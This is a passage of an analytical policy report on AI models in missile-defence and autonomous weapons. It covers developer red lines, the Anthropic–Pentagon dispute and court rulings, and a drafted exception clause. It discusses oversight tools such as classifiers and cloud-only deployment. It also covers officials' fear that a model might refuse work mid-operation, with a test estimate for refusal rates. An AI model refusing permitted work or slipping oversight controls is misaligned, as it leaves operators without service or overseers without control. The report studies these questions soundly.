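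Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that, in a later project, OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for drones, with no role in targeting or weapons integration. A model that only translates orders can still change what a weapon does. In 2003 a Patriot battery fired on an F/A-18 after an officer ordered launchers "to ready" without meaning to shoot. If a model misheard "west" as "east" in an order that sets where a weapon may fire, the weapon would fire in the wrong sector even though the model never chose a target.

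The table shows how the companies' rules apply to a model in each job on the same interceptor. The column on Anthropic's offer is based on Amodei's statement because Anthropic and the Pentagon never agreed on a contract for that offer.

| The model's job | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's offer to the Pentagon | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the launcher's software | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed after testing | Probably allowed |
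| Combining sensor reports | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed after testing | Probably allowed |
| Ranking threats, with a soldier approving each shot | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed after testing | Allowed |
| Choosing targets, with a soldier who can veto | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed after testing | Allowed if the oversight is "appropriate" |
| Choosing targets and firing, with nobody watching | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only where law or policy requires human control | Discouraged |

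Apart from Anthropic's public policy, the rules focus on the last two jobs. But a model that only combines sensor reports can also cause a mistaken shot. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado chose to fire, but they relied on a label that software had put on the screen. If a model had produced that label, the shot would still count as a human decision under every company's contract.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a definition that would close part of this gap. Bondar and Mande point out that Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its function, selecting and engaging targets, while officials still picture a drone or a missile. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike performs the same function. They would therefore count any agent that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon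 system, whether it runs inside a munition or as the software that commands one.

Under that definition, the model that runs the interceptor would itself be a weapon system, even if the launchers belonged to another unit. OpenAI's red line already fits this idea well, because software that assigns targets to launchers is "directing" them in the ordinary sense.

Bondar and Mande also offer a looser version, in which the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That is too broad for a red line, because it could include a program that schedules reconnaissance flights or decides which base receives more ammunition. Bondar and Mande want American forces to field such software sooner, not to restrict it, and they want the military to own it so that a chief executive cannot interfere.

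### Contracts, classifiers and the cloud

A developer can enforce its red line through its contract, technical safeguards around the model, and control over where the model runs. OpenAI says it uses all three, and it also places security-cleared engineers with the military.

A contract gives the developer a legal claim but little information about how the military uses its system. OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the agreement, but it would first have to learn of the violation. According to The Intercept, when a Bloomberg reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's engineers may see more, since the February amendment allows the company to send them to combatant commands, but their job there is to help people use the system.

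OpenAI runs its own classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. It says these classifiers let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude as well as into its contracts. Google, by contrast, agreed to help the government adjust the company's safety filters on request.

Even a good classifier would struggle with the interceptor, because a request to rank twelve radar tracks by threat and return the most dangerous one would read the same whether the answer appears on a soldier's screen or goes straight to a launcher. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to know what equipment on the Pentagon's network receives the answer, which the request would not show. A classifier that blocks too readily is also dangerous, because a refusal during a raid could leave the base undefended.

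OpenAI defends its cloud-only rule by arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge device", a computer in the field such as one inside a drone.

### Whether a remote model could choose targets

The argument holds for a weapon that operates without a communications link, such as a drone flying through jamming, but it is much weaker for a launcher with a data link. The CSIS paper distinguishes autonomy on board individual platforms from autonomy in the software that coordinates many platforms, which can run in a distant data centre. In the imagined interceptor, the radar sends tracks to the model, which sends back a choice, so the model doesn't have to be on board.

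Delay rules out only the fastest engagements. The time for an answer is roughly

delay = signal's round trip + wait before the model starts + length of answer ÷ writing speed

Sending a request and receiving the reply through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes about half a second. Suppose the model needs one second to start and then writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A bare answer of 20 tokens takes 1.7 seconds in total, and an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 11.5 seconds. These speeds are assumptions, but the cases differ enough that moderate changes to the speeds would not alter most of the table.

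| Attack | Time in which to choose a target | 20-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade from 100 m | Under 0.4 s | Too slow | Too slow |
| Supersonic missile inside gun range | Under 2–4 s | Barely possible | Too slow |
| Sea-skimming missile at 850 m/s | 23 s | In time | In time |
| Hypersonic missile in Michael's scenario, with 90 s to respond | 90 s, or about 30 s if tracking and interception must fit within it | In time | In time |
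| 24 drones together at 5 km | Under 100 s | In time | In time, if the model reviews them together |

For the grenade, the satellite link alone takes longer than the whole engagement. Against the sea-skimming missile, however, a remote model could reason for 11.5 seconds and leave a person about as long to check its choice. The cloud limit therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of a tank's active defences and drones that fight alone, but it does not by itself keep them from choosing targets in most of the missile and drone attacks that make people want automatic defence.

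OpenAI also does not define how far from a weapon a server must be. A rack of computers aboard an aircraft carrier might count as a private cloud or as an edge device, and it would have almost no signal delay.

Limiting the model to the cloud also lets OpenAI update its classifiers and keep the Pentagon from removing them, as long as OpenAI controls the safeguards on those servers. It also gives engineers a practical reason not to make the model the only system that can fire, because an enemy could then disarm the base by cutting the link.

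Anthropic's rules for civilian machinery would only partly suit the interceptor. For physical equipment that could cause serious harm, the *Usage Policy* requires that someone can stop it at any time, that a controller independent of the model enforces its operating limits, and that the equipment stops or holds a safe state if the connection fails. The independent controller would suit the interceptor well, because it would prevent the model from mistakenly firing beyond 10 kilometres. The connection rule would not suit it, because a launcher that stops during a raid leaves people exposed, whereas a robot arm is usually safe when it stops.

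### Speed and accuracy against specialised software

Neither the Pentagon nor the developers appear to have published measurements comparing a general-purpose model with fire-control software on the same radar data. Michael told reporters that Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, but that compares general-purpose models with each other, on work where a person reads the answer.

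Fire-control software is faster than a language model because it runs on the weapon's own computers and performs a narrow calculation, such as whether an object's path leads to the ship, without writing anything out. The older Rapier missile system needed six seconds to go from detection to launch. The model in the example would take almost twice as long to produce one reasoned answer, and in that time a missile travelling at 850 metres a second would cover nearly 10 kilometres.

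Accuracy is harder to compare, because the error rate depends on how often the system asks. If a model labels a friendly aircraft afresh every second and is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one wrong label in a minute is

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6%

Requiring two consecutive "missile" labels before launch would reduce this to about 0.006% if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because an aircraft that resembles a missile at one moment tends to resemble one a second later, so the actual reduction would be much smaller.

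A fixed rule about speed and course always produces the same result from the same data, and engineers can test it on both sides of the threshold. It can still be wrong, as the loss of the Tornado showed. Weapons makers also have machine-learning software that is much smaller than a frontier model. The Intercept cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning on Nvidia chips, so a developer's refusal to supply a large model does not stop others from building such weapons.

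A general-purpose model is more useful when the relevant evidence is not on the radar. It could compare a track with a flight schedule, or connect a pilot's radio call with a symbol the crew has labelled a missile. During the Gettysburg shootdown, a model monitoring the radio could have alerted the crew within a few seconds to the call to stop shooting, without choosing a target or firing anything. OpenAI's and Google's contracts and Amodei's red line would allow such a model. Anthropic's public policy would probably forbid it, because a warning to hold fire is still part of fire control.

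## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over missile defence

Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon work in 2026 after a dispute in which missile defence was the best-known example. Officials say Dario Amodei told them to call his company if missiles were heading for the United States. Anthropic calls this false and says every contract it proposed allowed missile defence. The court records settle part of the argument but do not establish what Amodei said.

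### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a prototype contract with the company in July 2025.

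Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and decided that Anthropic's terms were too restrictive, SecurityWeek reported. That autumn the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

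The two sides used "exceptions" in opposite senses. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the company's two bans as narrow exceptions to a general permission. When Michael complains about exceptions, he means uses that Anthropic would allow despite its ban on autonomous weapons. A missile defence clause would have been an exception in Michael's sense.

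### The missile question

During the talks, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States. Semafor first reported the exchange on 24 February 2026. The Washington Post soon published a different account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Michael later gave two more versions.

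| Who gave the account | When the exchange took place | Threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, to Semafor | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view, to Semafor | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | An exception for missile defence |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | One intercontinental ballistic missile | Call, and the company would work it out |
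| Michael, on a podcast | During three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile | An exception |
| Michael, in a court declaration | 4 December 2025 | Any use that crossed a red line | Call in real time to ask for an exception |

The exchange most likely took place on 4 December, the date Michael gave in his declaration, which fits Semafor's report. The Post implies January, but treats the exchange as the one Semafor had described. Michael says he put several scenarios to Anthropic over the three months, so he may have asked about missiles more than once.

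How unreasonable the alleged answer was depends on the type of missile. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so there would be time to telephone the company, though it would be foolish to do so. If officials had only 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile, they could not wait for the company to answer the phone.

An Anthropic spokesman called the officials' version "patently false". Michael's declaration is the only account in which a named participant in the talks says that Anthropic wanted a call. He made it almost four months after the meeting, while defending his department in a lawsuit. Anthropic has as much reason to prefer its own version. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions, and it read Michael's account as describing an offer to permit an exception.

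Both versions could come from the same conversation. If Amodei said that Anthropic would approve further exceptions as needed, he may have been describing how to amend a contract, while Michael may have thought he meant that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic during an attack. This is a guess, but it would explain why each side sounds so sure.

A call to Anthropic could not have done much. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts, and its limits on military use were purely contractual. On a call, it could have waived a contract term, but it could not have made the model comply if it refused a request. A commander who skipped the call would have stopped the missile but breached the contract. The alleged answer is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, though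 requiring an officer under attack to call first would still be a bad rule.

### The emails

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Amodei made his reliability argument in them, and on 15 January he explained Anthropic's proposed limits in detail. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

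The Next Web reported that Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive."

That sentence is too strong as a description of Pentagon policy, because officials have to decide whether a weapon is for local defence when they apply the exemption in Directive 3000.09. Michael could reply that the exemption only determines who must approve a weapon, and that drones that ram other drones can also ram trucks.

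Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" mainly because of surveillance. American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. He wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In an email of 15 February, he suggested that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of that email.

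The missile exchange took place in a meeting, so the emails are weak evidence of what Amodei said, but they better indicate how far apart the two sides were by the end. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Michael's scenarios and the next 20 years

Two days later, Michael gave his side on the *All-In* podcast. He said the military needed AI for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which would put American weapons in space. His main scenario was the Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. Michael thought an automatic response would carry little risk, because it would happen in space and the target would be "something that's trying to get you".

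Michael's other examples were the laser over the sleeping soldiers and a drone swarm. He said Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then another for the swarm. He did not say clearly whether the swarm was attacking American forces or belonged to them. If it was American, the exception he described covered more than defence.

Michael objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. An unnamed Pentagon official similarly told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

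A list would grow because each new use may need its own negotiated conditions. In the scenarios, an interceptor in space will meet few friendly aircraft, while a laser defending a base may have to distinguish drones from helicopters all night. A developer could reasonably accept the interceptor but demand more testing, or a human supervisor, for the laser.

How much this matters depends on how long the contract lasts. Suppose the military finds two new defensive uses for AI each year, and each has a 95% chance of fitting an exception that the lawyers have already written. The chance that all of them fit over 20 years is

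0.95^40 ≈ 13%

Michael would then be right that the list would almost certainly fail at some point. But Anthropic's 2025 agreement ran for two years, and the chance that the list would cover all four new uses in that period is about 81%. The parties could add any missing uses when they renewed. A need that arises in the middle of a war is harder to handle. Michael's talks with Anthropic took three months and produced no agreement, which is far too slow for a unit facing a new kind of drone.

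A general standard avoids this by leaving every new case to the government, which is also why Anthropic objects to it. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular weapon, so under an "all lawful uses" contract the Pentagon could approve a fully autonomous weapon and lawfully run it on Claude. It could also rewrite the directive. If Anthropic had accepted the standard without its two bans, it would have given up the whole red line, including the part unrelated to missile defence.

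### A supplier's limits and the government's control

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the court record, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later he publicly accused Anthropic of trying to seize such a veto.

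Hegseth argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the country fights, and that a company should not be able to overrule them through its terms of service. The argument gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. If ten companies each supply a component and each insists on a different prohibition, the finished system has ten prohibitions that no voter chose, and a commander has to remember all of them.

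Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed only the right to decide what it sells. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, argued in court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had reached the same conclusion before the designation: "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract."

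I find this persuasive as long as the buyer can turn to another supplier. Until early 2026 the Pentagon had hardly any alternative, because Claude was the only AI model it had authorised for classified work, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. A sole supplier's refusal is harder to distinguish from a veto. That problem became much smaller once xAI and OpenAI had agreed to supply classified systems, and the Pentagon could have solved the rest by ending the contract. Semafor also cited an argument from the legal publication *Lawfare* that Congress should set these rules, not a defence secretary and a start-up in private talks.

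### Fear of refusal and fear of error

Michael traced his alarm to the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a software company that supplied Claude to the military, about Claude's role in the raid. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Michael told the podcast he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened for the next fight". He raised this with Hegseth and described the leadership's reaction as a "whoa moment".

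The court record gives him a little support. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The military's version has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything. Amodei also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation its executive had asked about.

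Training may still have left the model itself inclined to refuse. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they deploy it, and they could test for this with little effort. If Claude refused in none of 300 varied simulated attacks, the testers could be about 95% confident that it would refuse in fewer than one in 100 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). They would have to make the simulations realistic, since a model may respond differently to requests that the testers did not think of.

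Amodei feared the opposite, that the model would act when it should not. This error is more expensive to test for, because testers need thousands of friendly flights in realistic conditions. It is also harder to guard against, because ordinary fire-control software can take over a second or two after a model refuses, but no backup can undo a hit on a friendly jet.

People can die when a missile defence system fails to fire or when it fires at the wrong target. Patriot did not fire at the missile that killed soldiers at Dhahran, and it shot down the Tornado, killing the crew. A contract that permits missile defence removes a legal obstacle but does not make either failure less likely.

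### Whether missile defence was the real disagreement

By March 2026, both sides agreed that Anthropic was willing to allow Claude's use in missile defence. Michael said on the podcast that the company had offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, which is closer to Anthropic's account than his own officials' version is. Semafor reported that Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. The district court recounted the dispute at length without mentioning missiles.

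The Pentagon's statements about autonomous weapons in general were less consistent. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying them. A week later Michael said he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". SecurityWeek linked his remarks to plans for more autonomy in swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. Those weapons are much closer than an interceptor in space to what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

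The dispute over missile defence was therefore about who would decide future cases. Michael chose an example in which a supplier's refusal would look absurd, and Anthropic conceded that case. The concession did not settle the dispute, because he wanted a contract under which he would never have to ask permission. The two sides also disagreed about surveillance, for which nobody had an equally easy example.

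Distrust made a compromise harder. Horowitz said that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the dispute as much a political fight as one about military use. Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures reported by The Next Web.

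Amodei justifies his red line on autonomous weapons by AI's unreliability, yet he was willing to let Claude automate missile defence. These positions are compatible if a person supervises the system, if few friendly aircraft are nearby, or if the alternative is letting a missile hit a city. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which condition it had in mind. This matters because a supervised laser used over a busy base meets only the first.

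### The designation and the court rulings

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for that order.

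The Pentagon issued its formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The district court in California suspended the measures before it on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic's restrictions gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The court rejected this, holding that the law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is doing neither. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first.

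The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under a broader law from 2018 and declined in April to suspend that designation. The California injunction stayed in force, although The Next Web described the April decision as reversing it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not use old versions for ever. Antipov's *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026)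 reports that the majority also reasoned that the Pentagon did not have to risk an AI refusing to work during a combat operation.

The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

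Neither court decided whether AI should run autonomous weapons or whether Anthropic's ban was wise. An exception for missile defence might not have changed the outcome under the majority's reasoning, because Anthropic would still have rejected "all lawful uses" and trained the next version of Claude. The ruling makes any red line that the Pentagon dislikes legally risky for other developers, no matter how many defensive uses the red line permits.

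On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the full court takes the case or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems, including those for missile defence.

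## How an exception for defensive systems could be worded, and where it fails

Emil Michael objected to exceptions because nobody can list every future use of AI in defence. A developer could avoid this problem by exempting any weapon that meets general conditions, instead of listing uses. After the UN conference in November, a treaty is unlikely to set those conditions soon, although Austria had hoped for a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", according to a United Nations transcript.

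### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule bans every autonomous weapon. Anthropic's public policy has this effect for ordinary customers. According to Just Security, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. To show that a weapon violates a complete ban, a critic has to prove only that it can select and engage targets by itself, and its maker may well advertise that it can. But the ban also takes protection away from the people whom the weapon would have defended.

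Another option is to exempt weapons whose purpose is defensive. When the UN expert group considered wording of this kind, Ireland's delegate called the words "designed to" another loophole, according to a UN transcript. A government can easily declare a defensive purpose, and its critics then have to prove that it intended something else. A weapon's design also doesn't reliably predict how it will be used. Russia has fired S-300 missiles, which Soviet engineers designed to shoot down aircraft, at ground targets in Ukrainian cities.

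A third kind of rule relies on features that an outsider can observe. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft treaty wording for two such limits. One would ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and the other would restrict the remaining systems to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

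Armed forces already observe similar limits much of the time. They generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Under a feature rule, the user has to show that each condition held, and can often do so with a map and a log. But the ICRC's two limits do not separate defence from attack, because a tank is a military objective by nature even when parked far behind the front. A developer that wants to permit only defence must also require the target to be incoming.

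The last option is to replace the ban with a requirement that whoever wants to field an autonomous weapon prove its performance. Horowitz argues that armed services should only have to show that such a weapon "can be effectively and legally used, like any weapon system". Dario Amodei's objection that current models are too unreliable also implies a similar standard. But this standard would allow far more than missile defence. One of Horowitz's examples is an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers and fires once it has identified them. Good test results could justify that aircraft, even though it would attack bombers with people on board.

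| Rule | Ship's gun on automatic | Drone that hunts trucks | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | A critic: that the weapon can select its own targets |
| Exception by purpose | Allowed | Allowed if its owner can call the hunt defensive | A critic: that the owner intended something else |
| Exception by features, including an incoming target | Allowed against missiles | Forbidden | The user: that every condition held |
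| Reliability standard | Allowed after good tests | Allowed after good tests | The developer or armed force: that errors are rare enough |

Only the feature rule reliably separates the two weapons. It can also include a reliability standard by requiring good test results.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration. No developer or government has proposed it.

> The developer's models may not choose a weapon's targets or order it to fire unless a person approves each target. The weapon may engage without that approval only if all of these conditions hold:
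>
> 1. The target is an uncrewed object, such as a missile, shell or drone, on course for a protected place or platform.
> 2. The activation order names the protected place or platform, the maximum distance from it at which the weapon may engage, and when the order expires.
> 3. The target is already in flight. The exception does not cover fire at whatever launched it.
> 4. Independent testers have measured the whole system's errors in conditions like those of the engagement, and the errors are below a limit fixed in the contract.
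> 5. A person is watching the system and can stop it.
> 6. The system records its sensor data, the limits in force and every engagement, and cleared auditors can read the records.

A weapon that fails a condition can still be used, but a person must approve each target, which slows the defender's response. Weapons that qualify remain subject to the other safeguards. New Zealand's delegate similarly argued at the UN talks that leaving some systems out of the definition should not exempt them from otherwise relevant safeguards.

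The clause requires the target to actually be uncrewed, however the computer classifies it. If the clause required only "an object that the system classifies as uncrewed", the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could have met that condition, because its computer had labelled the jet a missile. Under the clause as written, the shot would have been a breach, though nobody at the console would have known it.

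The ICRC (2026) wants autonomous weapons confined to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The clause omits this limit because it would rule out automatic defence of a city, where the weapon protects civilians. The tests should instead measure how much harm falling debris and stray rounds do to people nearby.

It also does not require that the operator lack time to review each target. A stricter developer could add a time limit, such as allowing automatic fire only when the operator has less than ten seconds per object. The weapon could then fire without approval at 24 drones that appear together at 5 kilometres, but it would have to wait for the operator if only one appeared at that distance.

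Some states would find even the stricter version too loose. Bangladesh's delegate argued that human control should extend to specific targets, not just a category, and "uncrewed and incoming" is a category. The argument is strong for weapons that attack vehicles, because a person usually has time to choose the target. When a missile is two seconds from a ship, a person doesn't have time, so this requirement would prevent the gun from firing.

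### Eight test cases

The table shows whether each weapon could fire without a human approving each shot if a developer's model chose its targets. A large model would usually be too slow for the gun and the vehicle system, so those rows are more a test of the wording than of any likely product.

| Case | Result | Deciding feature | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against a missile | Allowed | The missile is uncrewed and incoming | Stray rounds can hit friendly ships |
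| Vehicle protection with infantry nearby | Allowed only at tested distances from people | Tested conditions | Nobody can stop it in 0.4 seconds |
| Base laser against drones | Allowed | The drones are uncrewed and incoming | Helicopters and civilian drones nearby |
| Interceptor drones that search a wide area | Approval needed | Distance from any protected place | More debris may fall on cities |
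| Crewed aircraft | Approval needed | People are aboard | The system may mistake one for a drone |
| Return fire at a launcher and its crew | Approval needed | The launcher is not incoming | A soldier may approve by habit |
| Sentry gun such as the SGR-A1 | Approval needed | The target is a person | The gun may have an unused automatic mode |
| Space-based interceptors | Approval needed while the missile climbs | No clear course towards a protected place | A salvo may leave too little time |

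Vehicle protection systems easily meet the condition on targets, because a rocket-propelled grenade is uncrewed and incoming, but they can endanger people beside the vehicle. The Soviet Drozd, an early system fitted to tanks in the 1980s, threw out so many fragments that it endangered the infantry walking alongside. Newer systems aim smaller bursts more precisely, and an army can train its soldiers to keep their distance, but civilians in a street have no such training. The crew's ability to stop the system also helps little, because switching it off before entering a crowded street leaves the vehicle with no protection against grenades.

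A supervisor has a better chance of stopping a mistaken attack by a laser than by a gun, because a laser usually has to hold its beam on a drone for several seconds to burn through. An operator who notices within two seconds that the target is wrong may still prevent its destruction, but a gun would already have fired its first rounds. The laser's beam continues past the target, so the limits also have to cover what is behind the drone. In Michael's example of a base full of sleeping soldiers, the clause would require at least one of them to stay awake.

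#### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies have developed small interceptor drones to ram the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. An interceptor costs a few thousand dollars, far less than an air-defence missile. Typically, radar operators direct a pilot towards the attacker, the pilot finds it on camera, and software may steer the last part of the flight. An interceptor that searches by itself and attacks whatever it recognises as a target is a harder case for an exception.

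Such a drone can travel a long way from anything it protects. Suppose it flies at 80 metres a second and starts 5 kilometres behind an attacker flying at 50. It gains 30 metres a second, so the chase takes 167 seconds and covers more than 13 kilometres. If it first searches for ten minutes, it flies another 48 kilometres. A commander who allowed engagements only within 10 kilometres of a power station would rule out most of that flight.

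The chase also leaves time for approval. In nearly three minutes, a pilot with a camera can check whether the aircraft ahead has a cockpit. In Ukraine it might have one, because Ukrainian crews have hunted attack drones from Yak-52s, small propeller-driven training aircraft, with a gunner in the back seat. Airliners are less of a concern because Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022.

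The best argument for letting the interceptor search and attack alone is that its radio link can be jammed. If the pilot loses the link, nobody can approve the target or stop the interceptor, so it also fails the condition on supervision. Russia's attack drones often change course, so it is hard to tell early on where one is heading. A defender who waits until the destination is clear may have to shoot the drone down over a city instead of a field. The clause delays some interceptions and makes them more dangerous to people on the ground, and a country under nightly attack could reasonably reject it for that reason.

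#### Crewed aircraft and return fire

The clause weakens the defence against crewed aircraft only slightly. A jet that appears 28 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, takes 112 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for a person to review it. If the jet launches a missile, the weapon may engage the missile automatically because it is uncrewed. Telling crewed jets from uncrewed ones will get harder as air forces add uncrewed jets that look similar on radar, such as the collaborative combat aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its pilots. A cautious system would treat a jet as crewed whenever its classification was uncertain.

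Return fire looks defensive too, since it answers an attack and may prevent the next one. Counter-battery radars track a shell and calculate where it came from, and some vehicle protection systems can pass an attacker's location to the vehicle's gun. Sending that location directly to a weapon would be a small technical step.

The clause forbids this because a mortar on the ground is not incoming and has people standing around it. If the radar locates the mortar to within 50 metres, the crew could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 8,000 square metres, larger than a football pitch. The circle may contain a house, and a crew that expects return fire may have driven away before the shells land. It is less clear whether the ICRC's proposed wording forbids this, because a mortar is a military objective by nature and a system that responds to the path of a shell is not obviously triggered by a person.

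A base can require a soldier's approval for return fire and still be defended, because a gun can automatically shoot at the incoming bombs while the soldier decides whether to fire on the mortar. But the soldier may have only a point on a map to judge by, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that many would approve the strike without much checking.

#### Sentry guns

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras that detect people, for South Korea's border with North Korea. It can challenge an intruder to give a password. Accounts differ on whether it can fire by itself, and the company has said a person must decide whether to fire. An engineer at DoDAAM, which makes a similar South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version fired automatically. Customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake.

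A sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea is one of the strongest cases for allowing automatic fire at people. It stays in one place, nobody is supposed to be in front of it, and an attack could begin with very little warning. The clause still excludes it because its targets are people. North Korean soldiers sometimes walk across the border to defect, as one did in August 2024, and from a distance a defector can look the same as an infiltrator. The ICRC cites the risk to surrendering soldiers as one reason for its proposed ban on targeting people.

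The clause would require a person's approval even for a gun that recognised surrender perfectly, so a developer that adopts it takes a position on principle as well as engineering.

#### Interceptors in space

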